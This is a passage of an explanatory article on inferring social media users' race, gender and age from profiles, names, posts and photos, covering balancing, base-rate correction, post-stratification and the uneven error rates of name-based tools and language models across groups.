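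From these profiles they made three datasets. The strictest included only profiles with a keyword followed by a word for a person, as in "Asian guy". A looser version used the score and the four filters. The balanced dataset included all 7,756 Hispanic users they had found and the same number of the highest-scoring users from each other group. They tested their models using a survey in which Twitter users had reported their own race.

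| Dataset | Users | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keyword matches | 2.50 million | 26.8% | 53.8% | 11.3% | 8.1% |
| Keyword plus person word | 112,000 | 51.2% | 40.8% | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| Score and four filters | 135,000 | 42.2% | 45.9% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Balanced | 31,000 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Survey (test set) | 3,572 | 80.8% | 9.5% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

The Hispanic share fell from 11.3% of keyword matches to 1.4% under the strictest rule. Some of the lost profiles probably used "Latin" for a language or a kind of music. But "Latina" already describes a person, so few people need to write "Latina woman", and a rule that requires the longer phrase discards many genuine statements of identity.

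The users who remained were also more likely to have enabled location sharing, with rates between 49% and 56% in each group, compared with 33% in a random sample of a million users. Bots in the random sample may explain part of this gap. Wood-Doughty and colleagues could not tell whether differences between their four groups came from race or from who chooses to mention race in a profile.

### How balancing moves errors between groups

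The team trained the same word-based model on different datasets, using up to 200 recent tweets per user. They compared their own data with about 2,100 users from older datasets, whose labels came from paid strangers. The table shows recall for each group in the survey.

| Training data | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' labels | 95.1% | 49.8% | 19.1% (printed as 0.9%) | 0.9% (printed as 19.1%) | 83.2% |
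| Score and four filters | 78.9% | 74.3% | 7.4% | 25.6% | 72.4% |
| Balanced | 41.1% | 77.1% | 16.7% | 51.3% | 43.3% |
| Strangers' labels plus balanced | 81.1% | 68.7% | 20.1% | 30.1% | 74.6% |

The paper almost certainly swaps the Hispanic and Asian figures in the first row. With the same training data, a second test on 113 users from each group gives 15.0% for Hispanic users and 1.8% for Asian users. The 19.1% printed for Asian users also doesn't match any whole number of users out of 113, while 0.9% matches one user. The older datasets contained very few Asian users, so one would expect low recall for them.

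Training on balanced data instead of the strangers' labels raised recall for Black users by 27 points but cut overall accuracy almost in half. Both can happen because most people in the survey were White. Out of 1,000 people with the same racial mix, 95 would be Black and 808 White. A model trained on the balanced data would correctly identify 26 more of the Black users but misclassify 436 more of the White users.

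Errors shift in this way because many users' tweets fit more than one group. A model makes the fewest mistakes in training by assigning these users to the group that supplied most of the similar examples. If most training users are White, the model labels ambiguous users as White and misclassifies those who are not. Training on equal numbers from each group does not make the tweets more informative, but it leads the model to assign many of the same users to the previously smaller groups, so it misclassifies more White users.

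The comparison does not show the effect of balancing alone, however. Wood-Doughty and colleagues had already given more weight to examples from rare groups in every dataset. The balanced dataset was also about 15 times larger than the one labeled by strangers, and its labels came from profiles. Some of the loss for White users may have occurred because the balanced dataset contained those who stated most clearly in their profiles that they were White, which few White Americans are likely to do.

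Which model looks better also depends on the test set. On the test with equal numbers from each group, the model trained on balanced data scored 48.9%, compared with 40.9% for the model trained on strangers' labels. A model trained on both datasets also scored 48.9% on that test and still reached 74.6% on the full survey. Researchers who can add examples from small groups therefore have a better option than discarding examples from large ones.

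### Correcting for a different base rate

Balanced training also distorts a model's probabilities. Suppose 6% of group B and 4% of group A write in a particular way. In training data with 1,000 people from each group, 60 members of B and 40 members of A write this way, so a calibrated model gives such users a 60% probability of belonging to B. If the model is then applied to 900 members of A and 100 of B, 36 members of A and 6 of B write this way, so the correct probability is 6/42, or about 14%.

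An analyst can make this correction without retraining the model. The odds of B are the probability of B divided by the probability of A, and

corrected odds = model's odds × (odds in the target population ÷ odds in the training data)

A score of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The training odds were 1, and the target odds are 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. The corrected odds are 1.5 × 0.111/1 = 0.167, which is a probability of 0.167/1.167, or about 14%. With more than two groups, the analyst multiplies each group's probability by its target share divided by its training share, then rescales the results to total 100%. If the training gave some examples extra weight, the training shares must include those weights.

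The correction makes the probabilities accurate but does not equalise recall. With a 50% threshold, the predicted group for the users in the example changes from B to A, including for the six who belong to B.

The formula assumes that only the groups' sizes differ between the training data and the target population. It fails if the members of B in the training data write differently from other members of B, for instance because they are younger or more willing to state their race. It also fails if the original probabilities were not calibrated, or if the analyst uses the wrong target share. National census figures, for example, can be badly wrong for a sample of people who tweet about one subject. The formula also cannot recover a group that was absent from the training data.

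A test in Barberá's study shows several of these problems together. One model predicted age from the accounts a user followed. Among users matched to voter records, 37% were 40 or older, and the model's precision for this age group was 63%. In a random sample of American users, workers judging by names and profile pictures placed only 9% in that group, and precision fell to 12%. If the model's error rates had stayed the same, the smaller share of older users would have lowered precision to about 22%, which accounts for most of the drop. The rest may have arisen because the voter-matched users differed from the random sample in other ways. Some labels may also be wrong, because strangers tend to underestimate older people's ages.

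### Estimating each group's chance of being on the platform

The correction requires knowing the make-up of the target population, which platforms rarely publish. Wang, Hale and colleagues estimated it for Twitter in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019). To do this, they built M3, which predicts users' attributes in many languages. It uses an account's username, display name, profile description and picture to predict the user's age group and gender, and whether the account belongs to an organisation.

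Most of the labelled profiles were in English. The team found these profiles with phrases such as "mother of two", written for five languages, and hid the revealing word during training so that the model had to learn from other evidence. To cover 32 languages, they first trained a model on pictures, which vary less than text from one language to another. They ran it on 37 million unlabelled profiles and used its most confident predictions as labels for training the text model. They also translated profile descriptions word by word, keeping only the descriptions in which the dictionary covered at least 80% of the words.

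These steps helped most where labelled data were scarce. The team measured performance with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the groups. On 4,732 profiles in 32 languages, the extra training data raised the score from 0.33 to 0.43 for age and from 0.88 to 0.92 for gender. Age scores still ranged from 0.28 for Bosnian to 0.73 for Slovenian and Welsh. Strangers had labelled the test profiles, so the scores measure agreement with those strangers' perceptions.

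The team then estimated *inclusion probabilities*. A group's inclusion probability is the chance that one of its members appears on the platform:

inclusion probability = members of the group on the platform ÷ members of the group in the population

If a region has 100,000 women in their thirties and 5,000 of them use Twitter, that group's inclusion probability is 5%, and each user stands for 20 women. Wang and colleagues predicted the age and gender of 3.2 million users and sorted them into local regions of 30 European countries. The simpler versions of their method used regression to find how many people each kind of user should stand for, so that the totals came as close as possible to the 2011 census. These versions assumed that a group has the same inclusion probability throughout a country. The most detailed version let it vary between regions.

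To test the method, they left out one region at a time and predicted its population. Using only the number of Twitter users, the estimates were off by 88% on average. Adding either age or gender reduced the error to about 60%, and adding both reduced it to 54%. The most detailed version, which also learned from census counts for each combination of age and gender, had an error of 33%, though part of that improvement may come from a change in the form of the model. When they left out an entire country, the same version's error rose to 81%, so inclusion probabilities from one country are unreliable for another.

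### Correcting totals and correcting individuals

A researcher can use inclusion probabilities, or known population shares, to correct an estimate for a whole population. This method, called *post-stratification*, calculates the average for each group and weights the groups by their size in the population. For example, if 70% of younger users and 40% of older users support a policy, and 80% of users are younger, the raw average is 64%. If the population is half young and half old, the weighted estimate is 55%. Barberá applied a more elaborate version to tweets about Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, using predicted gender, age, race, party and income.

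The weights are valid only if users hold the same views as non-users of the same age, gender and so on. A 70-year-old who posts on X every day may have little in common with other 70-year-olds. *Feeling Left Behind?* therefore presents its results as the feelings people expressed in posts with a location, not as those of the whole population. Averaging over a region reduces the distortion, but it doesn't add the views of people who never post.

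Post-stratification also does not correct individual predictions. In a hypothetical sample of 500 men and 500 women, a predictor that labels 100 men as women and 100 women as men gets both totals right but misclassifies 200 people. The inclusion probabilities that Wang and colleagues calculated from predicted attributes also leave individual errors uncorrected. If M3 regularly placed some 45-year-olds in the next younger age group, the regression would partly compensate by giving the older group more weight. The population estimate could then be accurate even though the predicted ages of those users were still wrong. These errors matter little for estimating how many older people live in a region, but a platform that restricts an account because of its owner's predicted age needs that prediction to be correct.

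### How data and models go out of date

A sample that matched a platform's users when researchers collected it will not match for long, because the users change. In Pew Research Center's two surveys, the share of American adults who use X fell from 21% in 2025 to 18% in 2026. The share who use TikTok grew from 21% in 2021 to 37% in 2025. Törnberg found that X's users became somewhat more male between 2020 and 2024 and that the audiences of most platforms aged slightly. The share of people who used no social media also rose by about 12 percentage points among those 65 and over and by 7 points among those under 30, but barely changed among those aged 30 to 64.

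These demographic changes were modest, and an analyst with recent survey figures can adjust for them with the base-rate correction. Changes in who posts can be much larger. When users are weighted by how much they post, X's partisan balance shifted about 50 points from the Democrats towards the Republicans over the same four years. A model that had learned to recognise a group partly by its political vocabulary would now be applied to posts from a different set of people.

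Language also changes over time, which the correction cannot fix. In the data that Wood-Doughty and colleagues collected, the words that most distinguished Hispanic users included "justinbieber", and those for White users included "realdonaldtrump" and "snapchat". These words reflect the celebrities, politicians and apps of the 2010s, and there is little reason to expect the same associations now. Age predictions are especially likely to become outdated because people keep some language habits as they grow older. Slang that identified 20-year-olds in 2012 may identify people in their mid-thirties in 2026, so a model trained on the older data would underestimate their age.

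Age labels go out of date, since someone who was 17 when researchers collected the data is soon an adult. Wang and colleagues updated their users' ages for this reason. Collecting new data would solve more of the problem, and the keyword method was meant to make that easy by letting other researchers rerun the same search on new profiles. But the method depended on a free sample of tweets that Twitter stopped providing in 2023.

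## Why predictions from names fail more often for some groups

Even with correct labels and complete, current data, a predictor that uses only names will make mistakes, because people from different groups share names. These mistakes are rare in some groups and very common in others.

### How a name becomes a label

A typical name-based predictor starts from a list of people whose gender or race is on record, such as American baby-name or voter records. It calculates what share of the people with each name belong to each group, and uses that share as the probability for anyone else with the name. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) gives the example of a list on which 77% of people called Leslie are women. The predictor gives every new Leslie a 77% probability of being a woman and, at a 50% threshold, labels them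 all as women. If the new Leslies have the same gender split as those on the list, the label is wrong for 23% of them.

No other rule does better with the name alone. Labelling Leslies at random, 77% as women and 23% as men, would be wrong about 35% of the time (0.77 × 0.23 + 0.23 × 0.77). Adding a million Leslies to the list would make the 77% figure more precise, but the label would still be wrong for about 23%. This is the *irreducible error*, also called the Bayes error rate, which remains when a predictor makes the best possible use of its inputs. For a single name,

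irreducible error = 1 − largest group's share of the people with that name

As in the earlier surname example, all the errors fall on the smaller groups, here the men and non-binary people called Leslie. A group therefore has a high error rate if many of its members have names that are more common in another group.

The shares depend on who is on the list. Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2022), in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, combined 36 sources from more than 150 countries and calculated an expected error of 42% for Leslie. The shares also depend on the target population. Lockhart and colleagues note that women made up 83% of the American Sociological Association's group on sex and gender but 33% of its group on mathematical sociology. If the original list was half women, the base-rate correction described earlier changes the probability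 that a Leslie is a woman from 77% to 94% in the first group and to 62% in the second. Labeling every Leslie a woman would therefore be wrong for 6% of them in the first group and 38% in the second.

In Van Buskirk and colleagues' three datasets of academics, between 76% and 88% of people had common names that strongly indicated one gender, and the method's labels matched the recorded gender for about 99% of them. For names only weakly associated with one gender, such as Kim, about 70% matched. The researchers also tested whether more information would help. Guessing each person's country from their full name changed few labels and did not consistently improve them. For names missing from all 36 sources, a paid service did no better than guessing "male" in two of the datasets and only slightly better in the third. They concluded that existing methods were close to the limit. More recent tests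 suggest that this is true of common Western names, but that better tools can still reduce errors in predicting race and in predicting gender from Chinese names.

### What 19,924 scholars reported about themselves

Lockhart and colleagues emailed people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals and asked about their gender, race and other characteristics. About 14% responded, giving 19,924 self-reports. The researchers then ran the names on the articles through four gender tools, including M3, and four race tools. They left out names for which a tool gave no prediction, so the error rates cover only the names it classified.

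The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of the scholars. It misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, or roughly 7% of women and 2% of men. The differences were larger in smaller groups.

| Group | Misgendered by genderize.io |
|---|---|
| All scholars | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

The best gender tool, a package for the programming language R, had an overall error rate of 4.4%. But it was wrong about every non-binary scholar (139 in the paper's text, 150 in one of its charts) because its only possible outputs are "male" and "female". All four tools showed the same general pattern, and large differences remained even when the researchers accepted only predictions with at least 99% confidence.

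The race tools did worse, even though a tool counted as correct if any label it returned matched any of the scholar's own answers. The best tool, predictrace, was wrong for 14% of scholars, and the worst was wrong for 53%. Predictrace misclassified between 55% and 80% of Black, Middle Eastern and North African, Filipino and "Other" scholars, but less than 10% of White, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars.

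Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars were among the easiest to classify by race but among the hardest to classify by gender. Their surnames are distinctive in American records, but their given names often do not indicate gender when written in Latin letters. A tool's accuracy for one attribute is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy for another.

Errors in predicting race also varied with parents' education, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. The results section reports more errors for Black scholars whose parents had PhDs than for those whose parents did not attend college. The researchers' summary, *What's in a Name?*, reports the same pattern, with an 80% error rate for Black people from highly educated families. The paper's introduction and discussion describe the opposite pattern. In both versions, the effect is reversed for Indian scholars, so a single correction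 for parents' education could not work for both groups.

### Chinese names in Latin letters

Lockhart and colleagues give the example of 张伟 and 张薇, a masculine and a feminine name that both become "Zhang Wei" in Latin letters. Pinyin, the standard system for writing Mandarin in Latin letters, reduces thousands of characters to a small set of syllables, as Complexity Science Hub's *About Not My Gender* explains. English-language databases usually drop the tone marks as well. A larger list of names in Latin letters cannot restore these distinctions. Spanish names, by contrast, often still indicate gender in English-language databases, and genderize.io made relatively few errors on Hispanic scholars.

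The original characters do not always show a person's gender either. Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, is a man, but the characters in his given name are more common in women's names, according to Complexity Science Hub's *This is Not My Gender*.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) measured how much information about gender remains when Chinese names are written in Pinyin. They took 10,000 given names from records of about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies and calculated the share of women among the people with each name. A tool that always chose the more common gender for each name would be right 79.7% of the time, averaged over the names. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous names, so the maximum accuracy for the whole Chinese population may be higher.

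Genderize.io labelled 79% of these Chinese names, and its labels were right for an average of 65% of the people who had them. Always choosing the more common gender for the same names would have been right for an average of 79%. About 21 percentage points of the tool's 35% error were therefore unavoidable using names alone, and the other 14 came from choosing the less common gender. Better data on Chinese names could remove only those 14 points.

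Language models left many of the ambiguous names unlabelled. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 28% of the 10,000 names and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 8%, and each was right for 79% of the people with those names. On the 735 names that both Haiku and genderize.io labelled, each chose the more common gender 85.4% of the time. Gemini did better than genderize.io on the names they both labelled (87.7% against 80.9%), so its accuracy did not come only from labelling easier names. For names where the more common gender made up at most 60% of holders, every tool was right for only 51% to 52% of people, which is close to chance.

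*Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three commercial tools on 11,999 marathon finishers from 137 countries who had reported their own gender. The table shows the share of runners who got a wrong label or no label.

| Tool | Women | Men | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Gender API | 12.3% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 18.6% |
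| genderize.io | 9.4% | 6.5% | 2.4% | 17.3% |

Error rates for Chinese runners were between 23% and 28%. Genderize.io failed on women about 1.5 times as often as on men, a much smaller gap than among the scholars, and NamSor had almost no gap. The disadvantage for women therefore depends heavily on the tool and the people tested, but all three tools did far worse on Asian names.

Raising the confidence threshold did not solve the problem. When Sebo and colleagues kept only NamSor's predictions with at least 90% confidence, the error rate among labelled runners fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but the share of all runners without a correct label rose from 4.8% to 21.7%. Many of the runners who lost their labels were from Asia.

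### Surnames shared by Black and White Americans

Many Black and White Americans have the same surnames because of the history of slavery. Since the two groups differ in size, predictions from these names are wrong more often for one group than for the other. In an invented population of a million people, 60% are White and 12% are Black. One surname belongs to 10 in every 10,000 Black people, 4 in every 10,000 White people and nobody else, so 120 Black people and 240 White people have it. Although the name is two and a half times as common among Black people, two-thirds of the people who have it are White. A surname-based predictor would label all 360 as White and be wrong about every Black person with the name.

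Pipal and colleagues found this pattern among North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Using only surnames and census figures, a tool called WRU correctly classified 96% of White voters but only 17% of Black voters. It labelled 82% of the Black voters as White. When the researchers added the racial make-up of each voter's neighbourhood, WRU classified 63% of Black voters correctly. Another tool, pyethnicity, reached 64% without addresses by using first names as well as surnames. Adding neighbourhood data or first names can therefore avoid much of the error from surnames alone, though both tools still mislabelled about a third of Black voters.

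But adding neighbourhood data to names creates a new inequality. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, found that BISG, the standard method of combining surnames with local census data, was more likely to label Black and Hispanic voters as White if they lived in richer neighbourhoods. Using a language model nearly halved this effect for Black voters in three states but did not reduce it for Hispanic voters.

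Dasanaike also compared language models with a version of BISG that used first and middle names, on samples with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Both methods received the voter's full name and county. In Florida, Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly identified 82% of Black voters, compared with 67% for BISG. It also correctly identified more Asian voters (73% against 60%) but slightly fewer White voters (88% against 92%). Overall accuracy was 84%, compared with 78% for BISG, so total errors fell rather than just shifting from Black voters to White voters.

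Other models did not reliably share this advantage. Of the 35 that Dasanaike tested at their lowest reasoning settings, only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat this version of BISG in all four states. The newer GPT-6 Luna was less accurate than GPT-4o in every state. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of the voters in a balanced sample as White and classified only a third of the sample correctly.

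How accurate a tool appears also depends on which voters are counted. In the test by Pipal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly classified 89% of the voters it labelled, well above WRU's accuracy. But it labelled only half of the voters in the test, and pyethnicity correctly classified 90% of that same half. Haiku labelled 82% of Hispanic voters but only 25% of Black voters, so it correctly identified 17% of all Black voters, no more than WRU did with surnames alone.

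Different tools often failed on the same people. When a language model labeled a voter whom pyethnicity had misclassified, the label was correct only 11% to 21% of the time, depending on the model. Irreducible error would produce this pattern. If a Black voter has a name that is much more common among White people, a tool with more accurate information about names will give the wrong answer with more confidence.

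Shared names also make it harder to predict religious sect in Lebanon. Dasanaike used Gemini to predict Lebanese voters' sects from their names and localities. It correctly classified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but 34% of Greek Catholics, whose names are much like those of other sects.

### People who change their names

A person who takes a spouse's surname may get one that is more common in another racial group. Lockhart and colleagues found that among people whose race predictrace got wrong, 15% of the women had published under different surnames, compared with 7% of the men. Men and women had almost the same overall rate of race errors, so comparing those rates would not have revealed that the causes differed.

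Among scholars who had changed their first name, genderize.io misgendered 1% of men, 9% of women and 69% of transgender people. Some people choose a new name because it does not indicate a gender. Gautam and colleagues cite a study in which half of the gender-nonconforming people who changed their names picked a gender-neutral one. Immigrants may also adopt a local name, and colonial governments forced Western names on many Indigenous people. In all these cases, a person's name can be accurate but still be poor evidence of their gender or ethnicity.

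### Gaps caused by overlapping groups

Genderize.io misgendered 57% of the 97 transgender scholars in the test, mostly because 53% of them were also non-binary. It has no correct answer for a non-binary person, whatever their name, and non-binary scholars made up 92% of those it misgendered. That leaves about 4 errors among some 46 transgender men and women, or 9%. This is about twice the rate for all men and women, but four errors are too few to show that transgender men and women have names that are harder to classify.

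The same overlap affects the results for disability. Non-binary scholars accounted for 60% of the errors among disabled scholars. Even among cisgender scholars (those who are not transgender), genderize.io misgendered disabled people 60% more often than others. This comparison may still include some non-binary scholars, because only 36% of the non-binary scholars called themselves transgender, and the researchers may have counted the rest as cisgender.

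Chinese women are an *intersectional group*, a group defined by two or more attributes together. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests they were about 6% of the women in the test but 40% of the women whom genderize.io misgendered. Leaving out all Chinese scholars would lower the error rate for women from about 7% to 4%. It would also lower the rate for men, so the tool would still misgender women about three times as often as men. The high error rate for Chinese women therefore explains many of the errors among women but little of the relative gap between women and men.

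The pattern also varies within the category "Asian". Women made up 76% of the misgendered Chinese scholars and 88% of the misgendered Vietnamese scholars, but only 46% of the misgendered Japanese scholars. A correction based on the average error for Asian women would be wrong for many of them.

### From academic names to display names

Overall error rates change with the mix of people tested. Genderize.io was wrong for 4.6% of the scholars in 2023 and failed on 8.0% of the marathon runners in 2026, a larger share of whom were from Asia. Lockhart and colleagues expected the rates for specific groups to be more stable, and the marathon results support this. The rates Lockhart and colleagues found, 43% for Chinese women and 13% for Chinese men, would average 28% in a group with equal numbers of each, which is close to the 26% for Chinese runners.

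However, both tests used names from official results or publications, while many people on social media use a nickname, a joke or a pseudonym. Lockhart and colleagues warn that trolls may also choose misleading names, and they recommend checking a tool's errors on the target population. A tool may give no label for "nightowl_92", or it may label a user with high confidence based on a fictional character's name. Since the error rates for scholars leave out names without a prediction, they would understate the share of social media users who get no correct label.

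Display names can also contain information that academic databases remove. A Chinese user who writes 张薇 keeps the feminine character, which a predictor that reads Chinese characters could use. But the software that Van Buskirk and colleagues released converts names to Latin letters before looking them up, which removes that information. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) used this software to classify almost 2.9 million social media users as men or women. Van Buskirk and colleagues reported 96% accuracy on academics, which is weak evidence of how well the method works on social media users.

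*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) tested a name-based tool on display names from a question-and-answer site for programmers. The tool agreed with human annotators on 84% of names but labeled as female only 59% of the names that annotators judged to be female. A manual review found that the tool was right in half of the disputed cases, and the revised labels raised its recall for women to 83%. Both recall figures measure agreement with perceived gender.

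## Predictions from writing, photographs and large language models

When a name is missing or misleading, a predictor can use the person's posts. A word-based model learns which words each group uses more often and gives every word a weight. In an invented example, positive weights indicate a woman and negative weights a man. The word "yay" has a weight of +0.5, "api" (a programming term) −1.0 and "developers" −0.9. A woman who writes software and uses each word once gets a total of −1.4. If the model starts from even odds, logistic regression converts this total into a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.4), or about 20%, that she is a woman, so the model labels her a man.

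Even if its weights are quite accurate, a word-based model learns a group's typical style and misclassifies members who write differently. As with a shared name, if most people who write a certain way are men, the best guess is wrong for every woman who writes that way.

### People who write unlike their group

Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, studied Twitter users whose language was untypical of their gender. They collected 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 Americans in 2011, an average of more than 600 per user, and inferred each user's gender from their first name. A logistic regression on the 10,000 most common words matched the inferred gender for 88.0% of users, compared with 56% for always guessing the majority gender. Because the labels came from names, some of the apparent errors may be users with misleading names,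 and no one could be identified as non-binary.

The researchers then took equal numbers of men and women and used an algorithm to group them by vocabulary alone. Most of the clusters were mainly male or mainly female, but there was no single male or female style. Women used about 40% more emoticons and abbreviations than men overall, though some clusters reversed this pattern.

| Typical words in the cluster | Users | Women | Emoticons and abbreviations per 100 words |
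|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly emoticons | 539 | 71% | 5.8 |
| "hipster", "#americanidol", "#oscars" | 1,376 | 63% | 1.8 |
| "wyd", "finna", "lmaoo" | 432 | 26% | 6.0 |
| "api", "ios", "developer" | 1,865 | 15% | 1.5 |
| All women | | | 4.3 |
| All men | | | 3.0 |

The mostly male cluster with the most emoticons and abbreviations also had features of African-American English. A model that treats emoticons as a sign of a female author would count them as evidence that these men are women, although other words could outweigh them. A pattern learned from all men can therefore fit Black men poorly.

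The programming cluster included about 270 women, and guessing gender from the cluster alone would misclassify them all. In total, 1,052 women were in mostly male clusters and 1,242 men were in mostly female ones, together about 18% of the users in the balanced sample.

Some gender differences in language come from differences in what people write about. Bamman and colleagues cite a study of blogs in which women more often kept diaries and men more often collected links to other sites. When the researchers compared blogs of the same kind, the gender differences in the types of words they studied disappeared. A model trained to predict gender from all the blogs together would rely partly on whether a blog was a diary, and would tend to misclassify men who kept diaries.

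A user's contacts often fail to correct these errors because they suggest the same wrong gender as the user's words. On average, 58% of the women's contacts were women, but the figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose words most strongly indicated a female author and 40% for the tenth whose words did so least. Men showed a similar pattern, with 78% male contacts in the tenth whose words most strongly indicated a male author and 49% in the tenth whose words did so least.

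Contacts alone predicted gender with 63% accuracy. Adding them to the word-based model improved predictions when there was very little text, but made no visible difference once the model had 1,000 words per user. If a person's writing and friendships both differ from what is typical of their gender, combining the two signals can make a wrong prediction more confident.

### Photographs

Early tests of face-analysis tools found large gaps in accuracy between groups. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers on photographs balanced by gender and skin type. Error rates reached 34.7% for women with darker skin but never exceeded 0.8% for men with lighter skin.

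Such a gap could easily go unnoticed in existing test sets. In the two collections that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. If a hypothetical tool misclassified 1% of lighter-skinned people and 20% of darker-skinned people, its overall error rate would be only 3.6% on a collection where 86.2% of people had lighter skin, compared with 10.5% on a collection with equal numbers of each group.

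*Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools* (Jung, An and colleagues, 2018) compared Face++ with tools from Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. All but IBM's were more than 90% accurate for gender. Only Face++ estimated race, also with more than 90% accuracy. All four did poorly on age. The researchers advised anyone using the tools to check results by hand and compare several sources.

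A tool's accuracy on collections of faces is a poor guide to how many social media users it can classify. In *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures* (Jung, An and colleagues, 2017), the same team ran Face++ on about 10,000 Twitter profile pictures. Face++ found a face in about 30% of them, and the team judged that about 80% of those faces probably belonged to the account holder. At these rates, even a tool that never misread a face would describe the right person for only about 240 of 1,000 users. It would give about 60 others the attributes of someone else, such as a child or a celebrity, and make no prediction for the remaining 700.

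Image analysis has changed since these results were produced. Language models can now consider a profile picture together with the rest of the account. In the 2025 test by Yang and colleagues, predictions of race and age improved modestly when the researchers added photographs, but they also switched models at that step. An overall improvement does not show whether errors still differ by skin type.

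### Guessing from a single post

Large language models can interpret whole sentences, so they might recognise that a programmer is a woman from a remark that older models, which weight individual words, would miss. But they too have learned which kinds of people usually write about which subjects.

The test by Pagan and colleagues shows how little large language models can infer from one post. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash the survey respondents' 10,000 posts, each without its author's name, profile or other posts. None of the three was among the strongest models available when the paper appeared in November 2026.

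Only Claude answered often enough to be evaluated on every attribute. It was right about gender for 69% of the posts it answered and about political ideology for 35%. The majority baseline, which always names the largest group, was right 54% of the time for gender and 31% for political ideology. On the other attributes, including race and age, Claude did no better than this baseline.

Claude identified Black and Hispanic authors more often than chance would predict, although Pagan and colleagues describe its recall for the smaller racial groups as close to chance. Claude answered "White" for 96% of White authors. If it had ignored the posts and answered "White" at that rate for everyone, it could have identified at most 4% of Black or Hispanic authors. It identified 17% of Black authors and 22% of Hispanic authors, so it got some information from the posts. Because most authors were White,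 its overall accuracy was still no higher than if it had always answered "White". In a group of 1,000 authors with the panel's racial mix, Claude would correctly identify about 26 Black and Hispanic authors but mislabel about 31 White ones. The estimates for the smallest groups are uncertain, since the panel had only 17 Asian authors.

Predicting an author's demographics from a single post is very hard. The posts averaged 92 characters, more than half contained a link, and a third were replies, so many must have contained almost no information about the author. People reveal more about themselves over many posts, and a model needs more evidence to assign someone to a small group than to a large one.

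A simple calculation shows why. Suppose, for illustration, that every post contains wording 1.2 times as common in the author's group as outside it. Each post then raises the odds that the author belongs to the group by a factor of 1.2. If half of all authors are women, a single post by a woman raises the probability from 50% to 55%, which is enough for a correct guess. Black authors made up 8.6% of the panel, so the odds start at 0.086/0.914, or 0.094, and one post raises the probability only to about 10%. It takes 13 posts to pass 50%, because 0.094 × 1.2^13 is just above 1.

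Real posts by the same person often repeat the same evidence, so the probability would rise more slowly. It may move in the wrong direction for someone who isn't typical of their group. For example, each additional post about programming would raise a model's estimated probability that the software developer in the earlier example is a man.

### When models decline to answer

GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to guess for most of the posts. Pagan and colleagues did not report accuracy where a model had answered fewer than 20% of the posts, because models tend to answer the easier ones. If one model answers all 1,000 posts and gets 700 right, and another answers only 100 and gets 90 right, their accuracies are 70% and 90%. The second model may still not be better at predicting demographics, because the first might have got 95 of the same 100 posts right. A fair comparison must either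 use only the posts that both models answered or include a rule for scoring refusals.

Language models differ greatly in how often they abstain from guessing a writer's demographics. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no demographic clues, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer who had written each one. The right response was to abstain. GPT-5 almost always did, while GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 almost always named a gender, race and social background. Larger models did not consistently abstain more often than smaller ones.

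When models guessed the writer's race, they nearly always answered "White", and most models guessed "male" far more often than "female". Some justified a guess of "female" by associating women with caregiving, empathy or planning. The questions were not social media posts and had no known correct answers, so the test measured how readily the models guessed and which answers they defaulted to, not their accuracy. Panda and colleagues found that encouraging the models to abstain greatly reduced the number of guesses.

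Although GPT-5 was cautious in that test, Yang and colleagues obtained demographic predictions from it by giving it profiles with names and posts. Researchers can also set the standard of evidence in their instructions. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a study of what personal texts reveal, instructs the model to answer "Unknown" when the texts do not support an inference and not to guess from stereotypes. It allows a guess about sex only when the writer refers to their own gender explicitly or concretely. This should prevent errors such as labelling a programmer male because of her job, but it also limits predictions of sex to people who mention their gender, who may differ from those who do not.

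Another approach is to accept a prediction only when two models agree. In *Polarization by Default*, an earlier study by the same team, Pagan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral the profile description and up to 20 posts of each Twitter user. They recorded an attribute as unknown unless both models gave the same answer. The models agreed 79% of the time on average, or 70% without profile descriptions. This rule removes mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that both make because they rely on the same associations, which are the mistakes most likely to affect atypical users.

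A model that declines to name an author's attributes can still treat groups differently. In their main experiment, Pagan and colleagues asked the three models to choose which posts to recommend based only on the text. The share of posts by authors aged 65 or over was on average 3.5 percentage points higher among the recommended posts than among the rest. The share by Black authors was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model.

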